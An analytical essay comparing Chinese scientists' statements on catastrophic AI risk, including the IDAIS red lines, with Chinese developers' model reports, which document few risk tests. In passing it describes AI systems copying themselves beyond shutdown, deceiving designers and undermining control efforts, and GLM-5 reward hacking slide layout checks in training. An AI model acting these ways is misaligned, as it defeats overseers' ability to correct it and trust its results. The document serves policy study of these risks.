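# Chinese scientists' concern about catastrophic AI risk and what Chinese AI developers document

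## The question and the two kinds of document it compares

Since 2023 a group of senior Chinese computer scientists and policy scholars has signed international statements about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, meaning the risk that advanced AI systems could do very large harm. The best known is Andrew Yao, the only person in China to hold the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Over the same years Chinese companies have become some of the world's leading AI developers, but the technical reports they publish with their models have contained little or nothing about that risk. Read separately, the two kinds of document give opposite impressions of how much people in China worry about AI.

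Two documents show the gap. The first is the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Yao and other Chinese and foreign scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024 at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They wrote that unsafe AI "may pose catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They proposed red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have, and said developers should have to demonstrate that their systems would not cross them.

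A little over two years later, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, looked for that sort of demonstration. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June, compared the documents that nine companies had released alongside their main models. It found no tests for catastrophic risk reported for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Zhipu's GLM-5. The institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk, as Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which is a reason to treat its grades with some care. The lack of reported tests is firmer evidence than the grades, since anyone can check the companies' reports. Mistral, a French company, also reported no such tests, so the omission is not peculiar to China.

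### Terms

Catastrophic risk covers several dangers that have little in common except their scale. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) give the example of an AI system that helps someone develop a dangerous pathogen in their Carnegie Endowment study, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Another catastrophic risk is loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer stop or correct it. For example, a model might copy itself to outside computers, so that switching off the original would not stop it.

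Content security is a different concern. It means keeping illegal, politically forbidden or socially harmful material out of a model's output, and most Chinese AI regulation so far has dealt with it. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, describes a 2025 standard under which developers keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, with breaches of "core socialist values" at the top. Such a test would mark a model down for speaking warmly of Taiwan's democratisation but might not detect that it gives good advice on growing a virus. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a company can truthfully report extensive *anquan* testing and mean mainly tests of content.

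A model report is the technical report or model card that a developer publishes with a model. Zhipu's report on GLM-5, for example, includes the model's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public set of tasks in which a model looks for vulnerabilities in real open-source software.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable a catastrophe, in order to judge that risk. The purpose is part of the definition. The Future of Life Institute did not count Zhipu's CyberGym score because Zhipu reported it as a measure of how good the model is. The institute did count the CyberGym result for Claude Opus 4.7, because Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, ran the benchmark as part of an assessment of cyberattack risk and drew a conclusion about danger.

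A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do if a model has them. No large Chinese developer in the index had one in June 2026, but DeepSeek published one on 3 December 2026. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, DeepSeek's framework names four areas of risk (cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and sorts unreleased models into three tiers.

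Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, is an example. Releasing weights matters for catastrophic risk because it cannot be reversed. Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a news report on the December policy, explains that once the weights are out, DeepSeek has less control over how others use the model, and the protective filters on its own servers do not cover copies run elsewhere.

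### The institutions

Most of the prominent Chinese signatories work at universities or state-backed institutes. Tsinghua University in Beijing is the country's foremost university for science and engineering. Yao is dean of two of its colleges, and two other regular signatories, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin, also hold posts there. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach China's leaders, and those at Tsinghua as especially well placed. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research centre, co-hosted the March 2024 meeting. Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-backed, helped host the 2025 meeting in Shanghai and runs its own safety evaluations.

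The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that also tests companies' models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in the newsletter ChinAI, reports that in July 2025 CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu for safety and security. Concordia AI is a Beijing consultancy that specialises in AI safety and brings Chinese and foreign researchers together to discuss it.

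Four developers come up most often. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 when its R1 model shook financial markets around the world. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models and is listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models.

The two kinds of document differ more sharply than the people who produce them, because some senior figures at Chinese AI companies have also signed the scientists' statements. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* website lists Zhang Peng, Zhipu's founder and chief executive, and Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner ByteDance, as signatories in Beijing. Tang Jie, who is both a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu's chief scientist, signed the statement from the Venice meeting later that year.

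### Three explanations

According to the belief account, Chinese developers are silent because people in China do not share the concern about catastrophic risk. According to the divided-elite account, China's scientists and its company leaders disagree about the risk, and each group writes what it thinks. According to the role account, people with similar beliefs write different things because their institutions expect different things of them.

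The accounts can each be partly right, but they lead to different expectations. If the belief account is correct, the silence should be hard to end by asking, whereas on the role account a new demand from a regulator, an investor or a foreign customer could end it quickly without anyone changing their mind.

### Why the comparison is uneven

People sign open statements as individuals. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, is the clearest example because he has signed more than one. In October 2025 a separate international statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) records who had signed at eight leading companies. Zhang was the only chief executive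 who had signed. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but none of those companies' leaders had, and the institute found no signatures from DeepSeek or Alibaba. When Zhipu released GLM-5 in 2026, it reported no test for catastrophic risk. Zhang's signature did not commit Zhipu to anything, and readers could not have learned his views from the company's report.

Signing also takes little effort and no laboratory work, and in March 2024 it seems to have carried little political risk. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, reports that the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day and that the officials responded with enthusiasm. The organisers had reason to describe the meeting as a success, but it seems very unlikely to have happened at all if the subject had been unwelcome.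 A serious dangerous-capability evaluation takes much more work. Anthropic brought in nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to probe Claude Opus 4.7 for the biological and chemical part of its assessment, and this was one of several exercises.

A professor risks very little by writing that AI might one day help to kill a great many people, but a listed company that wrote something similar about its own product would have to explain itself to several audiences at once. A model report goes out in the company's name, and regulators, customers and competitors all read it. According to the Future of Life Institute, the penalties that Chinese law allows against providers of AI services range from fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover to suspension of the service and, in the worst case, prison. Zhipu also has shareholders to consider. The Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover'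 Goes to Beijing* (2026) celebrated it as the first listed company in the world whose core business is general-purpose AI models.

The two kinds of document also differ in the period they cover. The Beijing signatories wrote about what could happen within their lifetimes, while a model report describes one model at its release. Someone could sign the statement sincerely, believe that this year's model is nowhere near dangerous, and leave catastrophic risk out of its report without contradiction. That defence was easier to make in 2024 than it is now, because by the middle of 2026 American developers were reporting models that could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities without human guidance, and Chinese developers were releasing models not far behind.

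Finally, American companies are an imperfect standard for judging Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute concedes that a fair comparison is difficult, because American companies tend to make voluntary commitments and publish them, whereas Chinese companies tend to follow government standards, including drafts not yet in force. A Chinese developer that publishes little may be waiting for instructions, or may already be dealing with officials in private. Comparing the scientists' statements with developers' documents still has some value, since the signatories themselves asked developers for evidence, but the gap between them is, on its own, weak evidence about what anyone believes.

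### What a silent report can mean

If a company's report doesn't mention catastrophic risk, an outside reader can't tell from the report which of at least three explanations is true. The people in charge may not think the risk is real. They may think it is real but not have tested for it, because they lack money or specialists or because no binding national rule requires it. Or they may have tested for it and kept the results private.

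The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. To try to get around this, it sent a 35-question survey to all nine companies in April 2026. Zhipu answered, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, so the survey provides no additional evidence about those two companies' practices.

Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek had been testing its models without publishing the results. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relay a September 2025 *South China Morning Post* story that the company had quietly completed an evaluation of "frontier risks", the usual term for risks from the most advanced models. The evidence is thin, because the newspaper's sources were anonymous and nobody has given the scope or date of the work. Chang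 and Hsiao also describe the evaluation as covering public safety and social stability, which could include a good deal of content security. Still, if the story is even roughly right, it would be wrong to infer from the blank entries for V4 that DeepSeek does not test its models for frontier risks.

Inferring that DeepSeek was unconcerned would be just as risky. The policy it published in December 2026 opens with the observation that a growing body of research suggests frontier models may already have the potential to cause harm on a systemic scale, as the business daily 每日经济新闻 reported in *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The company's managers either adopted this view in the six months after the index's evidence cutoff, or already held it but had not published it. The second seems more likely, given the reported 2025 evaluation, but the public record does not prove it.

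Of the other two companies in the index, Zhipu has a chief executive whose signatures make it hard to argue that nobody at the top is concerned. The remaining readings are that Zhipu does not test or that it does not publish its results. There is no signature from Alibaba's leadership and no survey response, so any of the three readings could be true.

The reason for a company's silence matters to all three accounts. The belief account is right only if a lack of concern is the usual reason, and the divided-elite account only if it is the reason among company leaders in particular. An evaluation that a company ran and then withheld would fit the role account best. It would not refute the other two, because a company can test for a danger its managers do not believe in if an official asks it to. Similarly, a published evaluation proves that somebody ran the test, but the reason may have been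 a pledge, a customer or a regulator rather than private worry about catastrophe.

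## What Chinese scientists have signed and said

Most of what senior Chinese scientists have signed about catastrophic risk comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series in 2023 with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The group held its fifth meeting in April 2026. Each meeting ended in a signed statement, and Yao signed all of them.

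### The five statements

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wrote that AI might soon be able to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also saw a serious risk that future systems would escape human control. Taking these risks together, they believed that "AI may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", meaning a threat to humanity's survival.

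The Oxford signatories asked governments to monitor large data centres and to make developers register any model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. Developers would undergo independent audits and give the authorities their risk assessments, their policies for managing risk and their predictions of how their systems would behave. The signatories also wanted red lines, though they did not say where to draw them. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. No developer of open-weight models could promise that for copies on other people's machines.

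The Beijing meeting of March 2024 took up that question. In the statement they published through IDAIS, the signatories drew five lines and called the list incomplete:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless a human explicitly approves and helps. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
- Power seeking: a system must not act to increase its own power and influence "unduly".
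- Assisting weapon development: a system must not "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: a system must not be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial losses or harm on that scale.
- Deception: a system must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other four lines.

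The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. Good behaviour so far doesn't show that a system lacks an ability, so a developer has to test for it with a dangerous-capability evaluation. The other two lines are harder to apply because the signatories did not say how much influence is undue or how much help with a weapon is substantial.

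The signatories in Beijing said developers should show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for instance through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". They also repeated a demand from Oxford that developers spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. Under their proposals, governments would register the most powerful models and the largest training runs. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets for its AI, which would bind Chinese exporters as much as American ones.

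In Venice in September 2024, the signatories wrote that catastrophic risks "could arrive at any time" and that the science needed to control very advanced systems did not yet exist. They asked governments to agree on emergency plans and incident reporting, and to fund research into ways of checking developers' claims and perhaps one another's. Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which Zhang Ya-Qin then headed, posted both language versions in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024).

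This statement describes developers' obligations in more detail than any other in the series. The signatories proposed early-warning thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below the thresholds, but for those above, the developer would have to write a safety case, a quantitative analysis good enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. The signatories wanted more than tests because testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. Independent auditors with access to the developer's staff, systems and records would check its claims before release, and monitoring would continue afterwards. For models above the thresholds, governments could also forbid further training or deployment until outside experts had approved the safety case.

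The Shanghai meeting, in July 2025, dealt mainly with deception and loss of control. The signatories wrote that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on the World AI Conference held in the city that week, identifies this sentence as a break with earlier statements, which had mostly placed the risks in the future. Concordia AI's chief executive signed the statement, so the consultancy isn't independent, but comparing the texts shows the same change. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories wanted governments to require rigorous safety evaluations of advanced models, adversarial testing, and monitoring before and after release. They also wanted red lines that an international body could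 help verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

In London in April 2026, the signatories turned to attacks by people using AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text. They expected groups or individuals with very little capacity of their own to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities "within the next year", and said some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged. They thought biological misuse was only slightly further off. They wrote that over two years the best systems had gone from well below experts with doctorates to above them at laboratory troubleshooting and writing experimental protocols.

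Their requests in London were also more specific. They asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted these thresholds set in a legal compact because voluntary commitments alone would not be enough. They also wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to dangerous models, so that they can repair vulnerabilities before everyone else gets access, and to verify the identity of users of the most capable models. The signatories noted that delay matters most for open-weight models. They asked developers of such models to research and adopt ways of filtering the most dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, but conceded that this would only slow its spread. These demands particularly affect Chinese companies, several of which built their reputations on open weights.

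The signatories grew more certain over these two and a half years, but the harms they described became smaller. The word "existential" appears in the Oxford and Beijing statements but not in the Venice or London ones. In London, the signatories wrote mainly about attacks that could shut down hospitals or power grids, or cause mass casualties, and near the end they mentioned loss of control as a future danger. A reader who finds human extinction far-fetched could still agree with most of the London statement.

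The London signatories said that some frontier systems could already carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The capabilities they described are close to the older Beijing red line on cyberattacks, though they did not say that any model had crossed it.

### Who was supposed to see the evidence

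To meet the combined standard in these statements, a developer would have to test a model before release for the dangers the red lines are meant to prevent. If the model came close to crossing a red line, the developer would have to argue in writing that it was safe, let outsiders check the argument, and keep monitoring the model after release.

Most of this evidence, however, was meant for officials. At Oxford, the signatories wanted developers to share their risk assessments with "relevant authorities" and to satisfy regulators that their systems would not cross the red lines. At Venice, the scientists also wanted developers to make their case to their own country's authorities. A model report that omits the tests the scientists asked for therefore does not in itself breach their request, because a Chinese company could, in theory, have run every test and sent the results to a ministry.

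That defence has limits, because the Venice signatories wanted a safety case that would convince the scientific community, and scientists would have to see it to be convinced. They also wanted independent audits to provide transparency. But neither demand requires every developer to publish its results, and the usual comparison with American model reports, some of which run to hundreds of pages, sets a standard of openness that the Chinese signatories didn't quite ask for.

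### Who signed in Beijing

Thirteen of the roughly two dozen people who signed the Beijing statement worked in China. The table groups them by their main employer at the time, based on the IDAIS list of signatories.

| Employer in March 2024 | Number | Chinese signatories |
|---|---|---|
| University | 5 | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Fu Ying (Tsinghua); Yang Yaodong (Peking University) |
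| State-backed institute | 4 | Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan (Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence); Zeng Yi (Chinese Academy of Sciences) |
| Ministry or ministry think tank | 0 | None |
| Company | 4 | Zhang Peng (Zhipu); Li Hang (ByteDance); Tian Tian (RealAI); Tian Suning (China Broadband Capital and AsiaInfo) |

Two of these placements are debatable. Huang was also a professor at Peking University. The list gives no employer for Fu Ying, but Tsinghua AIR names her as director of the university's Center for International Security and Strategy later that year. She could also reasonably be counted as government-linked, since she is a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

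The company row is most relevant to the gap between scientists and developers. Two of its four signatories, Zhang Peng and Li Hang, held senior posts at companies that build large models. The other two are Tian Suning, an investor, and a signatory from RealAI, which works on AI security. So the Beijing red lines had support from industry as well as academia, and the head of one of China's best-known developers signed them.

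People from AI developers also signed the later statements, one at a time. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed at Venice, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Shanghai model developer StepFun, signed at Shanghai. No one from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot is on any of the first four lists. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, was among the chief executives who met the scientists on the second day in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but he isn't on the Beijing list.

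American developers are hardly better represented on the same four lists. The only employee of a leading American developer to sign was Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, who signed at Venice and Shanghai. (Dan Hendrycks, who signed at Shanghai, advised xAI but ran a non-profit.) No executive of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic signed any of the four. The absence of a company's leaders from these lists therefore doesn't show that they are unconcerned, since the leaders of American companies that publish long assessments of catastrophic risk are absent too.

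Two signatories on the Shanghai list, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, worked at CAICT, which is under the industry ministry. Nobody from a Chinese ministry or a ministry's think tank had signed before. The list also includes two researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Their director, Zhou Bowen, took part in the meeting but is not on the list.

### Statements outside the dialogues

Several of the same people have signed stronger or broader statements elsewhere. In May 2023, before the first dialogue, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that put the risk of human extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. "Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress", published in *Science* in May 2024, warns that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan were among its 25 authors.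 Co-writing a paper is better evidence of a considered view than signing a statement, because co-authors have to answer for the paper's argument, though outsiders can't tell which of the 25 wrote what.

The Superintelligence Statement of 22 October 2025 went further than anything from the dialogues, which had asked for conditions on building very advanced AI. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Yao and Zhipu's Zhang Peng signed it. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also lists Zhang Ya-Qin as a signatory.

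The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations General Assembly the month before, is less radical. Its website lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi as individual signatories, and Zhipu, under the name Z.ai, among the supporting organisations. The company thus endorsed the claims that AI could soon far surpass human abilities and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics, and that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively.

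The call that Zhipu endorsed asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 and requires nothing of the organisations that sign it. Still, Zhipu was willing to write about catastrophic risk in its own name in September 2025, yet it reported no test for it when it released GLM-5 a few months later. Ignorance of the subject or a general fear of mentioning it can't explain this omission, since Zhipu had already written about it. The role account can explain it, because a call to governments and a report on a company's own product have different readers and purposes.

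### Four people in their own words

Signing a joint statement shows that a person could accept its wording, which is often a compromise. The most frequent signatories' own statements are a better guide to their views, and those statements differ.

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the most outspoken. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that he told the UN Security Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction. MIRI is an American research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, so it had good reason to collect such remarks and leave out milder ones. But Zeng has made the point elsewhere. In February 2026 he discussed superintelligence with a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, in an interview headlined "Better slow than sorry" in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026).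 For the Global Call, he said that AI as well as humans should practise the "unity of knowing and acting", a phrase from Confucian philosophy.

Yao's public remarks have become sharper and more specific. When the Oxford statement came out, he said only that the world should "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI". *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports his view in July 2025 that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was arriving faster than people had expected. Yao was also concerned that AI safety has no theoretical guarantees, whereas designers of traditional algorithms can often prove what their algorithms will do. This is a natural worry for Yao, who made his name in the theory of computation. MIRI also quotes him on models that deceive people and on "existential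 risks".

Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, talks mostly about money and engineering. In 2023 he called it "crucial" for governments and AI companies to invest heavily in safety research, as CHAI reported. Two years later, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, credited him with calling for continued research spending to define red lines.

In May 2025, Euronews (2025) quoted the policy scholar Xue Lan comparing AI with nuclear accidents, which rival governments don't want in each other's countries because "it's not in their interest". Someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely could still accept this argument, and it is better evidence of why Xue thinks cooperation is possible than of how worried he is. MIRI reports that he and Zeng later joined a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders.

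### Is it diplomacy?

A sceptic could read all of this as diplomacy, meant to show foreigners a responsible China, and therefore as weak evidence of what the signatories believe. The dialogues began abroad, and a Western-run organisation, the Safe AI Forum, has hosted or co-hosted them since 2024. Their message, that countries should cooperate and keep AI under human control, is close to what the Chinese government already says. According to Concordia AI, Premier Li Qiang argued at the 2025 World AI Conference that humanity should always control AI. Some signatories also have a formal role in China's diplomacy. Singer and colleagues (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describe the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese institutes, as a coalition meant partly to represent the country abroad, and name Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan among its key figures.

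The Chinese texts give little sign that the scientists say less at home, or say it more gently, as one would expect if that view were right. Tsinghua AIR published the Oxford, Venice and London statements in Chinese on its own website. The Chinese wording is stronger than the English in some places and weaker in others. In English the Oxford signatories believed that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, but the Chinese version has *jiang* (将), which normally means "will". In the London statement, "some damage is now likely" became damage that is now "hard to avoid" (难以避免). Millions of lives at stake became tens of millions, but trillions of dollars became hundreds of billions, so a translator's slip is more likely than a policy. The Venice text is a little softer in Chinese, with very advanced AI arriving "sooner" (更快) instead of "imminently".

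The scientists also presented the Shanghai statement to senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies, according to IDAIS, much as they had presented the red lines in Beijing sixteen months earlier. They asked their own officials to regulate their own industry more strictly, which they would be unlikely to do if they only wanted to impress foreigners. The leaders of China's AI industry have probably heard these concerns through the meetings, though which executives attended in Shanghai is not public.

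People who signed nothing at the dialogues have voiced similar worries. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, on AI in April 2025. That July he told the World AI Conference that once AI is in charge of its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". At the same conference Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. Concordia AI reported both speeches and noted that Zheng had not spoken publicly on the subject before. The conference has a large foreign audience, and outsiders do not know whether Zheng told the Politburo the same thing.

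Diplomacy probably explains much of where and when these scientists sign, and why officials let them. It is a weak explanation of what they write, because the demands would cost Chinese companies a lot and the scientists repeat them in Chinese. It is harder to answer the subtler objection that Chinese scientists may be able to speak freely about catastrophic risk only because the government finds the subject acceptable. If so, we would stop hearing from the worried ones if the official line changed. That wouldn't make their concern insincere, but public statements would be a poor measure of how much concern exists.

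### How many scientists this is

Only about 25 people based in China signed at least one of the first four statements, and several of them signed three or four. The organisers invited them, so they are not a random sample of Chinese computer scientists, and the co-hosts' staff are prominent on the lists. In Beijing, three of the 13 Chinese signatories came from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which co-hosted the meeting. In Shanghai, five came from the two Chinese co-hosts, including the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, where Yao is dean. Tsinghua AIR reported that only some of those at the Oxford meeting signed, so even some invited guests disagreed or at least did not agree publicly.

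Chinese academics have also criticised this way of talking about AI. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, described scientists and policymakers from China and elsewhere nodding gravely as Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and a signatory of the dialogues, spoke in Shanghai about whether AI would replace humans. This "apparent consensus", Dong wrote, "masks a profound paradox" in how the world governs AI. The essay appeared on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu Ying directed when she signed at Venice, so even colleagues at one institute may disagree on the matter.

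The lists show that the concern extends to senior figures in China, including the country's only Turing laureate, a former president of Baidu, a leading adviser to the State Council (China's cabinet) and the chief executive of a major developer. They are not evidence of how common the concern is, because Chinese researchers who dismiss it would not appear on them.

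## What Chinese model reports say about catastrophic risk

The main text of the GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026), a report credited to Zhipu and Tsinghua University, has no section on safety, no discussion of misuse or refusals, and no dangerous-capability evaluation. The scientists asked for such tests, and their statements were signed by both Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, who is listed as an advisor on the report.

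This overlap is evidence against the divided-elite account, in which the scientists worried about catastrophic risk and the companies that don't discuss it are separate groups. Tang had signed a warning about catastrophic risk and is credited as an advisor on a report that doesn't discuss it. The evidence is modest, because an advisor may have had little say in the text.

### What the reports contain

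Most of the main text of *GLM-5*, which is about thirty pages long, covers the model's design, training, adaptation to chips from seven Chinese manufacturers, and benchmark scores. Zhipu set three goals for the last stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good answers. It wanted answers to be correct, to show "emotional intelligence", and to be of high quality for the type of task, but did not include refusing dangerous requests among the goals.

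The word "alignment" appears in the report. In AI safety, it usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend, and much of the concern about loss of control is that alignment could fail. Zhipu's "human-in-the-loop style alignment" refers to writing style. The company showed the model examples of answers written by human experts so that it would sound less verbose and formulaic. Searching the report for safety terms would therefore return passages unrelated to catastrophic risk.

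Zhipu also describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. When its engineers trained GLM-5 to make slides, the model learned to cut off overlong text and manipulate the spacing, which satisfied the layout checks without producing better slides. The engineers closed the loopholes, which was a sensible response to a harmless problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic searched transcripts for reward hacking when it assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.7 could automate AI research. Zhipu's example shows that a Chinese report can include material relevant to a risk assessment without assessing the risk.

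DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) is more than fifty pages long, but its table of contents has no heading on safety, misuse or risk. The headings cover the model's design, the computing infrastructure, two phases of training, standard benchmarks, and performance on Chinese writing, search, office work and coding. The heading closest to safety is "sandbox infrastructure", which refers to closed environments where an AI agent can run code, and DeepSeek lists it under training infrastructure.

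On reasoning benchmarks, DeepSeek places V4 marginally behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about three to six months behind the frontier. According to the Future of Life Institute, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, an early warning set below the level that Google treats as critical. DeepSeek therefore had good reason to run a similar test on V4, although a model that reasons almost as well may not be almost as good at hacking. Press reports of a private evaluation in 2025 make it plausible that DeepSeek ran such a test, but its published results don't include one.

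Alibaba's latest flagship model had no report to examine at its launch. Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August with its size (2.4 trillion parameters), leaderboard rankings and skills, and scheduled the release of the weights for the following week. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or model card, or disclosed its training data and methods. Alibaba's researchers do write such reports for other models, and Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) published one in April, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*. Alibaba had published so little about Qwen3.8-Max that the absence of anything on catastrophic risk tells us very little about the company's attitude to it.

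Moonshot AI also launched its model K3 before publishing the technical report. According to the launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), the weights would follow by 27 July, and the report would come with further details of the evaluations. In the model card, Moonshot AI documents its coding tests in detail, including which software each competing model ran in and which dated version of one set of tasks it used. Before the weights were due, two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined K3's hacking ability and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

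### The Beijing red lines against the reports

The signatories in Beijing named five things that no AI system should do or be able to do. The table below compares them with the documentation of the three Chinese flagship models in the Future of Life Institute's index. "Tested as a risk" means the developer reported a test it ran to judge the danger. "Measured as a capability only" means it reported a relevant score as a sign of quality. "Absent" means it reported neither. The second column gives the nearest heading in the index. The marks for V4 and Qwen 3.5 Max come from the index, and those for GLM-5 also draw on Zhipu's report.

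| Beijing red line | Nearest heading in the index | DeepSeek V4 | GLM-5 | Qwen 3.5 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Autonomous AI research and development | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Power seeking | Scheming and misalignment | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Assisting weapon development | Biosecurity and chemical risk | Absent | Absent (see below) | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | Cybersecurity | Absent | Measured as a capability only | Absent |
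| Deception | Scheming and misalignment | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Fourteen of the fifteen cells are "absent" and none is "tested as a risk". The index also has a heading for manipulation, which matches no single red line, and all three models are blank there too. The institute lists DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.5 Max as "Not Mentioned" under all five of its headings, so their published documentation does not mention catastrophic risk.

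GLM-5 is less clear-cut. Under biological and chemical risk, the institute records that Zhipu released the same version of the model that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations, but gave no details of them. So some evaluations probably took place, but they may have had nothing to do with weapons, since Zhipu had no safety framework setting out what its evaluations should cover, and Chinese companies' safety tests are often tests of content. We can't tell from this entry whether GLM-5 can help anyone make a pathogen.

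A more generous reader might also count ordinary programming scores in the first row. Zhipu reports that GLM-5 solved 77.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, and 52.3% of the tasks in a harder test where each change to a program builds on the previous ones. An AI system that improved itself would need skills like these. American developers test for self-improvement more specifically. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments and concluded that the model had no plausible chance of reaching its "High" threshold for self-improvement. Counting ordinary programming scores would change GLM-5's entry in the first row, and probably V4's, from "absent" to "measured as a capability only", but it wouldn't change any entry to "tested as a risk".

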